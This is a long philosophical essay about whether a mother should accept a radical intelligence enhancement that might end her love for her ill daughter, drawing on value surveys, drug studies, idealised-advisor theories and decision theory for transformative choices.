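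Adults' values change without any great gain in intelligence. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a large German survey that has questioned the same people over many years. In the 1990s, the importance people gave to marriage and children peaked at around age thirty and had declined by sixty. In 2004 and 2008, it peaked at the same age but then stayed fairly steady. The importance of success at work fell with age. Another study questioned Australian adults twice, two years apart. If everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else, the correlation between the two sets of answers would have been 1. It was 0.58 for the value people placed on directing their own lives and only 0.26 for power.

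Some of that movement probably comes from people answering carelessly or reading a question differently the second time. Even so, the woman can't assume that refusing enhancement would keep her values as they are. If the clinic ever treated a hundred parents and found that five had become more distant from their children after ten years, she would need to know how many untreated parents had done the same.

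Researchers measured the values of police trainees in England before their training and again nine months later. The results suggested that people who already held a value strongly were more likely to develop it further when the training encouraged it. If enhancement worked the same way, a mother who already loved her daughter intensely might come to love her more. But police training is long and appeals to people's values, whereas a brain operation could bypass them.

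Drugs come closer to the clinic's procedure, because they act directly on the brain. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) reviewed the research on healthy people. The best-known drugs are methylphenidate (Ritalin), prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy. The benefits were modest. A meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials found an improvement in long-term memory but no significant effect on attention, mood or executive functions such as planning. Modafinil clearly helped people who had not slept. In rested people it improved performance on some tasks, had no effect on many others and occasionally made performance worse.

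If these drugs hardly change how well people think, they can hardly show what a great increase in intelligence would do to love. They are more useful as evidence that an intervention in the brain can, as a side effect, change what people want even when it adds little or nothing to their intelligence. A large American survey estimated that almost one in twenty people who take prescription stimulants for non-medical reasons meet the criteria for dependence or abuse. These people have gained a powerful new desire, possibly at the expense of older ones, and greater intelligence did not cause it. European regulators also linked modafinil to risks of depression and psychosis. Similarly, some of Brennan's patients acquired new dispositions after deep brain stimulation.

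The drug studies support the earlier suspicion that the method of enhancement may be a greater danger than the intelligence it produces. They also give the clinic something specific to look for. Maslen and colleagues ask for more research into the effects of long-term use and into trade-offs, in which a drug improves one function while damaging another. Most of the trials they describe were short laboratory studies. They measured how well people remembered words or planned moves in a puzzle, so a volunteer could have become slightly colder towards his wife without any effect on the results.

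### Why people want to be more intelligent

The original argument assumes that people want enhancement for the sake of things they care about. People often give mundane reasons for taking stimulants. Maslen and colleagues mention studying, getting over jet lag and finishing household chores. A student who takes modafinil before an exam probably doesn't worry that it will stop her loving her family, and the drug's effects are too small to justify that worry.

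In *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, Sinead Prince doubts that the desire for greater intelligence is always a person's own. She argues that schools and employers reward a narrow kind of intelligence and penalise people who lack it, and that people then come to value it for its own sake, which she regards as a form of manipulation. In her view, much of the demand for cognitive gene enhancement comes from pressure to be productive rather than from a judgement that a cleverer life would be better. Prince supports this with research on testing and inequality in schools but does not use surveys of people who want to be enhanced, so it is hard to say how common such motives are.

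Where Prince is right, premise 1 is false, or at least much less interesting. A man who wants to be cleverer only to keep up with his colleagues has an instrumental desire. If enhancement made him stop caring about his standing at work, he might be better off and would have little reason to regret the change. Prince's argument gives him a reason to examine his wish for enhancement before he acts on it, but it has less force against the woman at the clinic. Her wish for her daughter to live did not come from an employer, and she would want the cure just as much in a society that didn't care about exam results.

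### Beyond the human range

The trend in these studies cannot continue in a straight line indefinitely. If ability follows a bell curve, the top 1 per cent begins at an IQ of about 135 and the top 0.01 per cent at about 156, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations. The share of men who said that family made their lives worth living was eight percentage points higher in the second group. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach nearly 90 per cent at seven standard deviations above the average, the limit that Benson-Tilsen proposes, and would pass 100 per cent a little beyond nine.

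Extending Li and Kanazawa's results in the same way gives an effect of about −0.24 for seeing friends often at seven standard deviations, so a person that intelligent would be noticeably less satisfied if she had an active social life. Together, the two lines predict someone who is devoted to her family but finds seeing friends often a strain. There is no reason to think that seven standard deviations of intelligence would produce such a person, because each line rests on two points that are close together compared with the distance it is extended.

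Some effects may also appear only above a certain level of ability. Young children enjoy noughts and crosses more as they get better at it, so a researcher who studied only five-year-olds might conclude that adults would love the game, because none of the children would have outgrown it yet. Conversation could be similar. Within the human range, a quicker mind may make other people more interesting, since one notices more about them. If there is a level at which the woman could predict every sentence of her husband's before he said it, surveys of gifted people would not show what happens there, because none of them is close to it.

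IQ stops working as a measure at extreme levels of enhancement. A score measures how rare a performance is among humans, and there is no human population in which to rank a mind a thousand times faster than any today. Even the score at Benson-Tilsen's limit is so rare that probably no one has ever reached it.

The gifted also have advantages that the first enhanced person would lack. They can find a few people nearly as able as they are, and they can read books by people who were more able. Their abilities came from ordinary human development, which also gave them an ordinary capacity for affection. The woman would have no peers, and her brain would be unlike any that people had had before. Both differences could matter more to her daughter than the size of the increase in IQ.

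The evidence suggests that close attachments would survive an increase in intelligence within the human range. The ablest people studied in large numbers mostly marry, and when asked what makes their lives worth living, they usually mention their families. Evidence that they need their friends less is weak and disputed. Interests seem to vary more with ability than family feeling does, so the woman's interest in her conjecture would be at greater risk than her love for her daughter. If the increase were moderate, she would have more reason to worry about the procedure's side effects than about the intelligence itself. The evidence gives her only a weak reason to hope that her attachments would survive a radical increase, because it comes from people whose minds are much closer to her present one than to the one the clinic is offering.

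## Whether a wiser self's desires have authority

Suppose the operation succeeds, and the enhanced self understands medicine, physics and other people better than anyone alive but no longer loves the woman's daughter. She thinks the woman's love was a kind of illusion. Since she is right about almost everything else they disagree about, she may be right about this too. If so, losing that love would give the woman no reason to refuse the operation.

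Better information often improves desires. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged and then learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Cases like these have led many philosophers to think that what is good for a person depends on her idealised desires.

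Idealised desires might matter because they are evidence of what is valuable, as an expert's opinion is evidence that a painting is genuine. But most defenders of these theories think that idealised desires make things valuable, as the philosopher David Enoch observes in a passage quoted in the forum post *Against Utilitarianism*. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports James Griffin's view that it is only reasonable to desire what is good. If Griffin is right and the woman's daughter is worth loving, an enhanced self who feels nothing for the daughter has missed something. If idealised desires create value, there is no independent value for the enhanced self to miss, and her authority depends on whether she counts as an idealised version of the woman.

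### Which desires survive full information

Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect her, while nobody praises or rewards her for reaching a particular answer. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child might think again and again about how rarely dogs bite, until his aversion faded. The aversion would then be irrational in Brandt's sense.

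The woman's love for her daughter would probably survive Brandt's test. It is hard to think of a fact about her daughter, or about the evolution of parental love, that would extinguish her love if she dwelt on it. Brandt also limited the relevant facts to the science of the day and evidence open to everyone. His test therefore concerns what she would want if she made full use of what people now know, not what she would want with a different brain. If she lost her love only after the operation, that love would not have failed the test.

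According to David Lewis's dispositional theory of value, as Bostrom (2003) states it in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, something is among your values exactly when "you would want to want it" if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. Bostrom uses the theory to defend enhancement. He argues that there may be pleasures or forms of love that we don't want, or even want to want, because we lack the capacities to become acquainted with them. If we would want to want them under those conditions, they are already among our values, and we can pursue them without giving up the values we have.

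This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing beyond our present understanding could be good for us, but it doesn't give the woman a reason to trust an enhanced self who is indifferent to her daughter. That self might remember every day they spent together but no longer feel what those days were like, in which case she may be less acquainted with loving her daughter than the woman is now. She might also wish she still loved the girl, and on Lewis's theory that wish is what counts. Bostrom also says the theory defines our values by our current dispositions. If the operation replaced the woman's dispositions, the enhanced self's desires would reveal the new ones rather than those that define her values now.

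Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes a similar point about moral judgement. A pill that made you think it right to murder children would not make it right, just as a pill that made you miscount the apples on a table would not change how many there were. On this theory, what is right depends on how your actual way of deciding would develop if you knew more, considered more arguments and understood yourself better. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes a related warning from the philosopher David Chalmers that an advanced AI must not fulfil our values by changing them. Making the woman content by removing her love would be similar.

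Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacked the viewer's brain. Enhancement is hard to classify this way because it can both give a person new knowledge and change how she responds to it.

### The wiser self as an adviser

A fully informed person doesn't want everything that would be good for her less informed self. The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which crazy88 co-wrote, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows, so she doesn't want to look it up.

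Peter Railton addressed this problem in 1986 by defining a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self becomes an adviser, and her own tastes no longer determine what is good for the person she advises. Connie Rosati later named such accounts Ideal Advisor theories.

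The distinction answers most of Kruel's examples, including the film that someone would recommend but not watch again. Kruel's mathematician might have no wish to hunt, but he would hardly say that, as a hunter with a tribe to feed, he should have wanted to study cellular automata. The woman's enhanced self may have settled the conjecture and stopped wondering about it, yet be glad that she once wondered. She may even feel nothing for the girl and still think that the woman should go on loving her, because that love gives the woman's life most of its point. On Railton's theory, the love would then be good for the woman even though her enhanced self didn't share it.

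All this assumes that the adviser wants the woman's life to go well. If enhancement weakened the adviser's concern for ordinary people, it might also weaken her concern for the ordinary person she used to be. She would then know everything about the woman but not care what became of her. She might want the woman to have whatever desires suited the adviser's own research, or have no preference at all.

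In another 1986 article, "Moral Realism", Railton suggests that the adviser consider what she would want if she were in the other self's actual condition and circumstances. This gives her a motive to take the question seriously, but it may be the wrong one. Loving a sick child is painful, and an adviser who imagined taking the woman's place but didn't care about the child might well want to be rid of the love first. She would then recommend the pill that stops a mother from minding her daughter's illness.

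We could instead require the adviser to care about whatever the woman cares about. Such an adviser would protect the daughter, but only because the woman cares about her. The adviser's greater intelligence would help her work out what the girl needed, but her advice about what to want would get its authority from the woman's own love.

An adviser who does care may still judge badly. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) calls the full-information approach "unworkable". One of Sobel's objections is that someone used to an ideal existence might see her former life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her earlier self would be better off dead. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently Yudkowsky, thought this might come from the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An adviser who judged lives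 by what they contained, instead of by how far they fell short of her own, could see that the woman had plenty to live for. Another commenter thought the adviser would want to raise the woman to her own level, not to see her dead. This conclusion is kinder, but it amounts to recommending the operation, and the woman still wouldn't know how much weight the adviser gave to her daughter.

### Near and distant wishes

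Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition resembles Railton's theory, but Yudkowsky intended it as a way for an AI to work out what humanity would wish for. As crazy88 points out, a method of finding out what is good can tolerate some errors that would refute a definition of good.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky's formula excludes Fred's desire to kill because it is based partly on the people we wish we were. The woman, by contrast, does not want to become indifferent to her daughter. The formula also requires the process to extrapolate our wishes in the way we want it to, which gives her a further ground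 for including her love.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to a person's present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. He also measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, which he calls spread, and how far it contradicts itself, which he calls muddle. He admits that all three measures are ad hoc.

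He thinks we should give less weight to an extrapolated self's recommendations the more distant she is from us, but that her warnings should keep their force for longer. If our remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. By this rule, the woman should take it seriously if her enhanced self would regard the operation as a terrible mistake, even if she couldn't follow the reasons. But she should give little weight to that self's assurance that she was better off without her love until someone could explain it.

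Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life we should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we do it unreliably and are too inclined to interfere. So the woman's doctors could not justify operating against her will by claiming that her wiser self would thank them.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

An adviser has to know what she is comparing. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life in the arts and a life in business. Each life would make us a different person, with different loves and hates. A full-information theory requires that one person could take in all these lives and compare them from a single point of view, and Rosati doubts that anyone could.

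The woman's adviser would have to know what it is like to live for her daughter, and also what it is like to live among enhanced minds and find the girl dull. Descriptions would not be enough if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them. But while the adviser felt the love, finding the girl dull would seem like blindness to her, and when she found the girl dull, she might see the love as a habit she had been lucky to lose.

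As crazy88 explains, Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgetting it before the next so that earlier lives don't affect later ones, and regains all her memories at the end. Sobel thinks this fails too. Someone who suddenly remembered thousands of lives might see things too differently from the person who had lived any one of them to judge that life properly. The process might also drive her mad. If we insist that the adviser stay sane, she may be too unlike the woman to speak for her.

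The post suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea inspired by Bostrom. Many versions of the woman, each developed along a different path, would vote and bargain with each other. None would need to forget anything, but each might misjudge the others' lives because she hadn't lived them. Someone would also have to choose the members. If the organisers happened to pick more versions who loved the daughter than versions who didn't, the woman would learn little from the vote about whether to go on loving her. One commenter asked why a vote should settle comparisons within one person when people don't accept a vote as the final answer to comparisons between different people.

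Sobel's deeper worry, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limits these theories remove have "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". This is close to premise 2 of the argument against enhancement, but here it counts against the adviser. If the woman's love depends partly on being unable to foresee everything her daughter will say, an adviser who can foresee it may have lost something needed to judge that love. Premise 2 therefore gives some support to premise 4. The more the woman's desires depend on her present capacities, the less authority a mind without those capacities has to dismiss them.

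Rosati's further objection applies even to an adviser who could compare every life. Norlin's (1995) review summarises it as the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so her informed self can take them into account. If one of the woman's ideals is to be a mother who stands by her child, an adviser who started from her motives would start from that ideal. This helps her only as long as the ideal survives the process that makes the adviser wise.

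### What vivid knowledge does to a desire

Brandt's test requires a person to represent the facts vividly. J. David Velleman objected that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how the facts are represented. The woman could learn about her daughter's illness from a table of survival rates, a film of a child in its last stages or a doctor's account of a typical day. All three could be accurate, and each might leave her with somewhat different desires. Showing her all three would not solve the problem if the order in which she saw them affected what she wanted. There may be no single set of desires that she would have with full information.

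An enhanced mind might represent people differently than we do. The woman and her enhanced self could agree on every fact about the girl but feel differently about her, because the woman thinks of her as her daughter while the enhanced self usually thinks of her as an immensely complicated physical process. The enhanced self's indifference would not then show that the woman had overlooked anything.

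Allan Gibbard argued that vivid knowledge can destroy desires we would rather keep. Someone who vividly pictured what was happening inside her fellow diners' bodies might become too disgusted to eat with them. An honest official who dwelt on everything a bribe could buy might begin to take bribes. On Brandt's test, the diner's wish for company and the official's wish to stay honest would be irrational. Most people would say that the official should avoid dwelling on what a bribe could buy.

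These cases are a weaker objection to Railton's view, because an adviser who felt the disgust could still want her earlier self to enjoy her dinner. They also suggest how greater intelligence could end the woman's love without showing that it was a mistake. If the enhanced self could picture every sick child in the world as clearly as the woman pictures her own, she might be so overwhelmed that she stopped feeling anything for any of them, and it would be strange to conclude from this that her daughter had never mattered.

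### Idealised selves that disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been drawn to the view that idealised desires determine what is valuable for a person, but he thinks people underestimate how strange an idealised self would be. A mind with anything like full information would be far larger than a human one, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between microscopic machines in very complex patterns. It can't explain the appeal, except by comparing it to happiness and to abstract jazz, and it thinks the patterns are probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but his galaxy-sized self warns that this would be a terrible mistake. If its desires determine what is valuable for him, the warning is correct. But its desires may have gone wrong as it grew, and he has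 no independent standard for judging whether they did.

Different routes could also lead to selves with different values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will regard it as a revelation. Someone has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection would include the novel. If the answer depends on the altruist's present attitudes, she can't be mistaken about which process is ideal, and those attitudes may conflict anyway. If it depends on her idealised attitudes, the reasoning is circular. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the process wouldn't help much either, since a successful brainwashing could easily meet that condition.

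Carlsmith still finds idealised selves useful. If hardly any of the selves he might plausibly become wanted something, he would take that as a sign that pursuing it was a mistake. But he regards them as advisers he can follow or ignore. A friend of his was upset to think that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self.

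Agreement among the woman's possible enhanced selves would mean more if they had reached it by different routes. If a thousand of them had the same operation and all stopped loving her daughter, that would mainly be evidence about the operation. One of Carlsmith's readers added that the more certain people are of their values, the more they risk by deferring to a process of reflection they don't understand. The woman could defer selectively. She might welcome a wiser self's opinion on how much of her desire for justice is a desire to punish, because she has never decided that herself, but she has no such doubts about her love for her daughter.

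Revision may damage even values that need it. A person reaches what philosophers call reflective equilibrium by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In one forum discussion, a commenter hesitated to treat their present values as their own because those values were inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, they reasoned, so such values could support both the claim that moving to equilibrium would be good and the claim that it would be bad. Another commenter expected the move to be so drastic that they might not recognise the resulting values, and preferred to keep treating their present values as their own.

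This caution seems reasonable. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but people don't reason that way. The woman can hold conflicting views about punishment without any effect on her love for her daughter. A process that demanded complete consistency might still remove that love, perhaps because she couldn't reconcile it with her belief that all children matter equally. She would rather be inconsistent than stop loving her daughter, and Carlsmith asks why consistency should be able to eliminate other values when it could be just one value among many.

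### Whether the way she changed can settle it

How the enhanced self lost her love might show whether the woman should respect that self's judgement. Philosophers often ask whether enhancement makes people less authentic, but their answers tend to depend on whether they think people discover a true self or create one. Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, avoids this dispute by asking whether a particular belief is authentic. She adapts four conditions that David Wasserman and Matthew Liao proposed for drug-induced emotions. The original conditions fit a loss of love better than Gordon's versions do.

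Wasserman and Liao hold that authentic emotions respond to the facts. Anger at a friend, for example, normally fades when we learn that the friend did not insult us after all. The daughter is the same girl she was on the morning of the operation, and just as ill. Her mother's indifference would fail this condition if it arose without any relevant change and would persist whatever happened to the girl. Gordon suggests testing a belief by asking whether the person would give it up in similar situations where she met good reasons to do so. The woman's husband could test her indifference in a similar way, by seeing whether it faded when the girl got worse or asked for her mother.

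Authentic emotions also leave room for other emotions. An enhanced self so absorbed in her research that she could feel nothing else would fail this condition. Gordon allows that intense concentration can be proportionate when a great deal depends on it, which would excuse a mother a week away from finding the cure.

Emotions should also be proportionate to their objects, so people normally grieve more for someone they love than for a stranger. By this standard, indifference to one's own child looks disproportionate. But an enhanced self who felt the same mild goodwill towards every child could reply that all children deserve equal concern, and that the woman's feelings were disproportionate. We could not decide who was right without already knowing how much more a mother should care about her own child than about others.

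The last condition is that the emotion should not make a person feel alienated from her former self, unless she deliberately chose the change that caused the feeling. The woman accepted a risk of indifference when she agreed to the operation, but the change she deliberately sought was greater intelligence. If she later felt that she was no longer herself, this would count against the authenticity of her indifference. But Davies's couple in politics looked back on their early love as naïve and didn't mind having lost it, and the woman might be equally comfortable with her change, in which case her indifference would meet the condition.

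The conditions are therefore better at detecting a sudden loss of feeling than one that seems natural at every stage. Gordon also presents them only as necessary, so an attitude could meet all four and still not be authentic. Even an authentic attitude would not give the enhanced self authority over the woman, since people can authentically fall out of love and still lose something good.

The woman might learn more by asking what reason her enhanced self could give her. If that self had discovered something about her daughter, or about love, that the woman could understand and would accept, she might have to admit she had been mistaken. If the enhanced self could say only that the reason was beyond her, the woman would be like a child who has to take an adult's word. Children are often sensible to do this, but the adult usually cares about them. The woman would be trusting someone who no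 longer cared about her daughter, and perhaps not about the woman either.

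## How to choose when the choice will change what you want

Even if the woman decides that her enhanced self has no special authority over her, she still owes the clinic an answer. The usual theory of rational choice is expected utility theory, in which a utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total:

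V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) U(a, s)

Here a is an option, s is a way the world might turn out, P(s | a) is how likely s would be if she chose a, and U(a, s) is the utility of choosing a and getting s.

The formula has only one set of utilities, U, which is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, because taking one doesn't change how much anybody likes being dry. The woman has one set of utilities today, with her daughter near the top, and might have a very different set after the operation. Pettigrew (2018) points out in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that the theory doesn't specify which set she should use. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he had seen friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with their friends.

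She might reply that her present utilities already cover this, since they include how much she now cares about respecting her future wishes. Pettigrew thinks this would be right if utilities were only a summary of a person's choices. But he takes them to be real strengths of desire, so he distinguishes what a person values at a given time from the utilities she should use to make a decision. She still doesn't know how her decision should take account of what she values at different times.

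Some apparent changes in value are easy to deal with. Suppose you like lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday someone offers to bring you a tub on Friday. You should ask for chocolate, because all week you want pleasure from eating, and only its source changes. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and saw no reason to learn to like it, since he would then end up eating it. The woman might think of some of her pastimes as replaceable sources of pleasure, but her daughter is not just a source of pleasure to her, or replaceable.

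### Big decisions and vampires

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that decision theory was meant for such cases. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. She thought decision theory similarly fits ordinary, middle-sized decisions. Big decisions change the person who makes them and are hard to reverse. In *Opting*, from the mid-1980s, she had already contrasted people who deliberately take such a decision, which she called opting, with people who convert or drift. Davies's couple in politics drifted, while the woman at the clinic would be opting, because she knows what she may be giving up.

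Ullmann-Margalit also suspected that people on such occasions often pick rather than choose, as a shopper picks one of two identical tins. But the shopper has no reason to prefer either tin, whereas the woman has strong reasons on both sides and doesn't know how to compare them.

L. A. Paul, who made the problem famous, imagines in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) that you have a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless, modern vampires drink only animal blood, and you would gain immortality, great strength and new senses. Your friends have all done it and say they would never go back, but also that no human can understand what it is like. So you can't compare the two lives by imagining them. Your friends' enthusiasm is of limited help too, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

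In a talk on the same subject, Paul says an experience can be transformative in two ways. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learnt without it, such as the taste of durian. It is personally transformative if it affects the rest of your life and who you are. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul thinks that having a first child, or receiving a cochlear implant after being deaf from birth, might too. A transformative choice is a choice about whether to have an experience of this kind, which is what the clinic offers.

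Paul thinks it is unsatisfying to rely on statistics about how most people respond to parenthood or to an implant, because you want to know what your own life would be like and to decide from your own point of view. She suggests choosing based on whether you want to discover who you will become. Someone might have a child partly to find out what sort of person parenthood will make her, and someone else might reasonably not want to find out.

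The problem with this proposal is that a person can strongly want to discover something even if the result is likely to be bad. The woman might be fascinated by who she would become, even though she might become someone who ignores a sick child. Curiosity about life as a pod person would be a poor reason to fall asleep in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Paul also says she is setting moral questions aside, but the woman cares most about what happens to someone else. The woman can know how much her daughter's recovery matters without knowing how an enhanced life would feel.

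Pettigrew also thinks Paul exaggerates how far ignorance prevents ordinary reasoning. In outline, he treats your future tastes as one more uncertain fact. Suppose a traveller rates pineapple at 6 and thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of rating durian at 8 and a 40 per cent chance of rating it at 1. Durian then has an expected utility of 5.2, so she should order the pineapple. This is close to the impersonal reasoning that Paul finds unsatisfying, but it gives an answer.

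This works for durian because many people have tasted it. Nobody has had the operation, so the woman would have to guess at the probabilities. The AI simulations that *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* considers as an aid to major decisions might not help her much either, since a simulation would have to be based on the life she has led so far.

### Liking a life while you live it

Some choices seem wrong whichever way you make them. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who knows she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. She can't decide by asking which choice she would regret, because she would regret both. Bykvist's solution is to count only how you would feel about a life while leading it, and to ignore how you would feel about it if you never led it.

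Suppose a woman would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8 if she married, but single life at 3 and marriage at 5 if she stayed single. Under Bykvist's principle, she should compare how she would rate each life while living it, which is 6 for marriage and 3 for single life. She should therefore marry, even though she will wish she hadn't.

If we look only at the years after the operation, the principle seems to favour enhancement whenever the enhanced woman would like her life more than the unenhanced woman would have liked hers. It also seems to favour becoming a pod person, if pod people are contented enough. Bykvist is writing about prudence, so a mother's duties to her child are a separate matter. But Agar's objection to becoming a pod person was also about prudence.

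Pettigrew has a related objection to judging a life by how well it satisfies, at each moment, the desires of that moment. He describes a writer, Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but sees little value in the work of writing it. She also knows that authors stop caring about having written a novel once they finish one. If she writes the book, she will never have what she wants at the time she wants it. Yet writing it would hardly be irrational. Similarly, a parent may save for a grandchild who will be born after her death, and her reason for saving doesn't depend on being there to enjoy the result.

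Later approval can also mislead. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the child will not face this risk. Deborah should wait, even though if she didn't, she would love the child she had, would not wish for a different one, and might be glad she hadn't waited. In a later paper on nudges, which are policies that steer people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein, that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

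Bykvist sees a deeper difficulty, which is that a person has no fixed standard for comparing her options if her preferences determine what is good for her and also depend on what she chooses. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that the view threatens to become incoherent if we also say that desires determine what is good for us while preferences determine what is better. The marriage example suggests why. The woman wants her life to degree 6 if she marries and only to degree 3 if she stays single, so marriage looks like the better life. But if she marries, she prefers being single, so by those preferences marriage is the worse life.

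### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit asked how far a later self can undo what an earlier self has decided. In Pettigrew's retelling of his example, Pyotr, a young Russian count and socialist, will inherit vast estates when his father dies and wants to give them to the peasants who farm them. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later his father dies, and Pyotr, now thoroughly bourgeois, asks her to cancel it.

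Parfit thinks she should refuse, even though the person who received a promise can normally release the person who made it. He argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man who received the promise, so he can no more release Anna than a stranger could. Whether he counts as the same man in this sense depends on psychological connectedness, the extent to which two selves share memories, beliefs and values.

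Our politics may influence our reaction. Suppose the young count had been a cruel landlord who feared becoming a socialist and made Anna promise to keep the peasants in their place. Few people would want her to hold the older, kinder man to that promise. The count changes by the same amount in both cases, so connectedness alone can't explain why they seem different. But Anna might have another reason to break the second promise, since keeping it would harm the peasants.

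Like Pyotr, the woman could ask her husband for a promise, perhaps to keep their daughter in his care if her enhanced self wants to send the girl away. On Parfit's view, an enhanced self who no longer loved her daughter could not release him from the promise. But the woman can also refuse the enhancement and never create that later self, whereas Pyotr would have grown older whatever he did and could only choose how to limit the damage.

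### Aspiring to new values

The woman has to accept or reject a whole new set of values in a single afternoon. Agnes Callard, in her account of aspiration, thinks that people usually acquire values more slowly. A student taking a course in classical music may not enjoy the music yet, but she can tell that there is something in it to enjoy. She knows that her present reasons for listening don't do justice to the music. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because the student acts on them in anticipation of a better understanding.

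Callard's account partly supports Bostrom. The woman might aspire to understand medicine or to be a wiser mother. With each step she would learn more about what she was aiming at, and she could change direction if it disappointed her. The clinic's operation would replace most of that learning. She could hardly aspire to indifference, because she sees nothing in it worth having.

Aspiration doesn't guarantee that the new values are good. A recruit who believes a cult has something to teach him may work sincerely towards its values for years, growing more confident as he goes. His early sense that the cult offered something worthwhile was mistaken, and his teachers have no interest in correcting it.

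### A vote for every self

Pettigrew wants to keep expected utility theory and change what goes into it. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short post, he suggests that you think of yourself as a collective made up of your past, present and future selves. Your present self has the power to decide, but it decides on behalf of all of them. So for each way the world might turn out, you take a weighted average of the utilities that your different selves give it:

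V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Each U belongs to one of the selves who exist in state s, and each α is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from state to state. The probabilities are your present ones. Pettigrew thinks your selves could not complain if you used your best current estimate of the facts, but could if you ignored what they wanted.

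Pettigrew finds few strict rules about the weights and mostly offers considerations to reflect on. Future selves deserve some weight because they have to live with the result. Past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices. He compares them to the grandmother of a student called Roshni, who gave up her own interests to educate Roshni. The grandmother is now dead, but Roshni can reasonably count her wishes when deciding whether to go to university. The woman's past selves have presumably given up a good deal of sleep for her daughter, and their wishes would count in favor of her love.

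The other considerations come from Parfit. We may care more about selves who share our memories and beliefs, and about those who share our values, particularly the values that bear on the decision. If the clinic keeps its promise about memory, the enhanced self will be close to the woman in memories and beliefs, but very distant in values if she has lost her love for her daughter.

Pettigrew argues that equal weights, though they might look fairer, would make it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose a campaigner has always rated her oppressive society at 2, and could turn it into one that she would always rate at 4. Or she could train herself to like oppression, and would then rate her present society at 9. If one past, one present and one future self count equally, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, while campaigning scores 4. She should therefore adapt if the weights are equal,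 a conclusion that Pettigrew calls "monstrous". We could avoid it by giving no weight to a self who has come to approve of oppression, but he thinks there are milder cases in which nobody's values are wicked and the person has still sold out.

### The woman's sum

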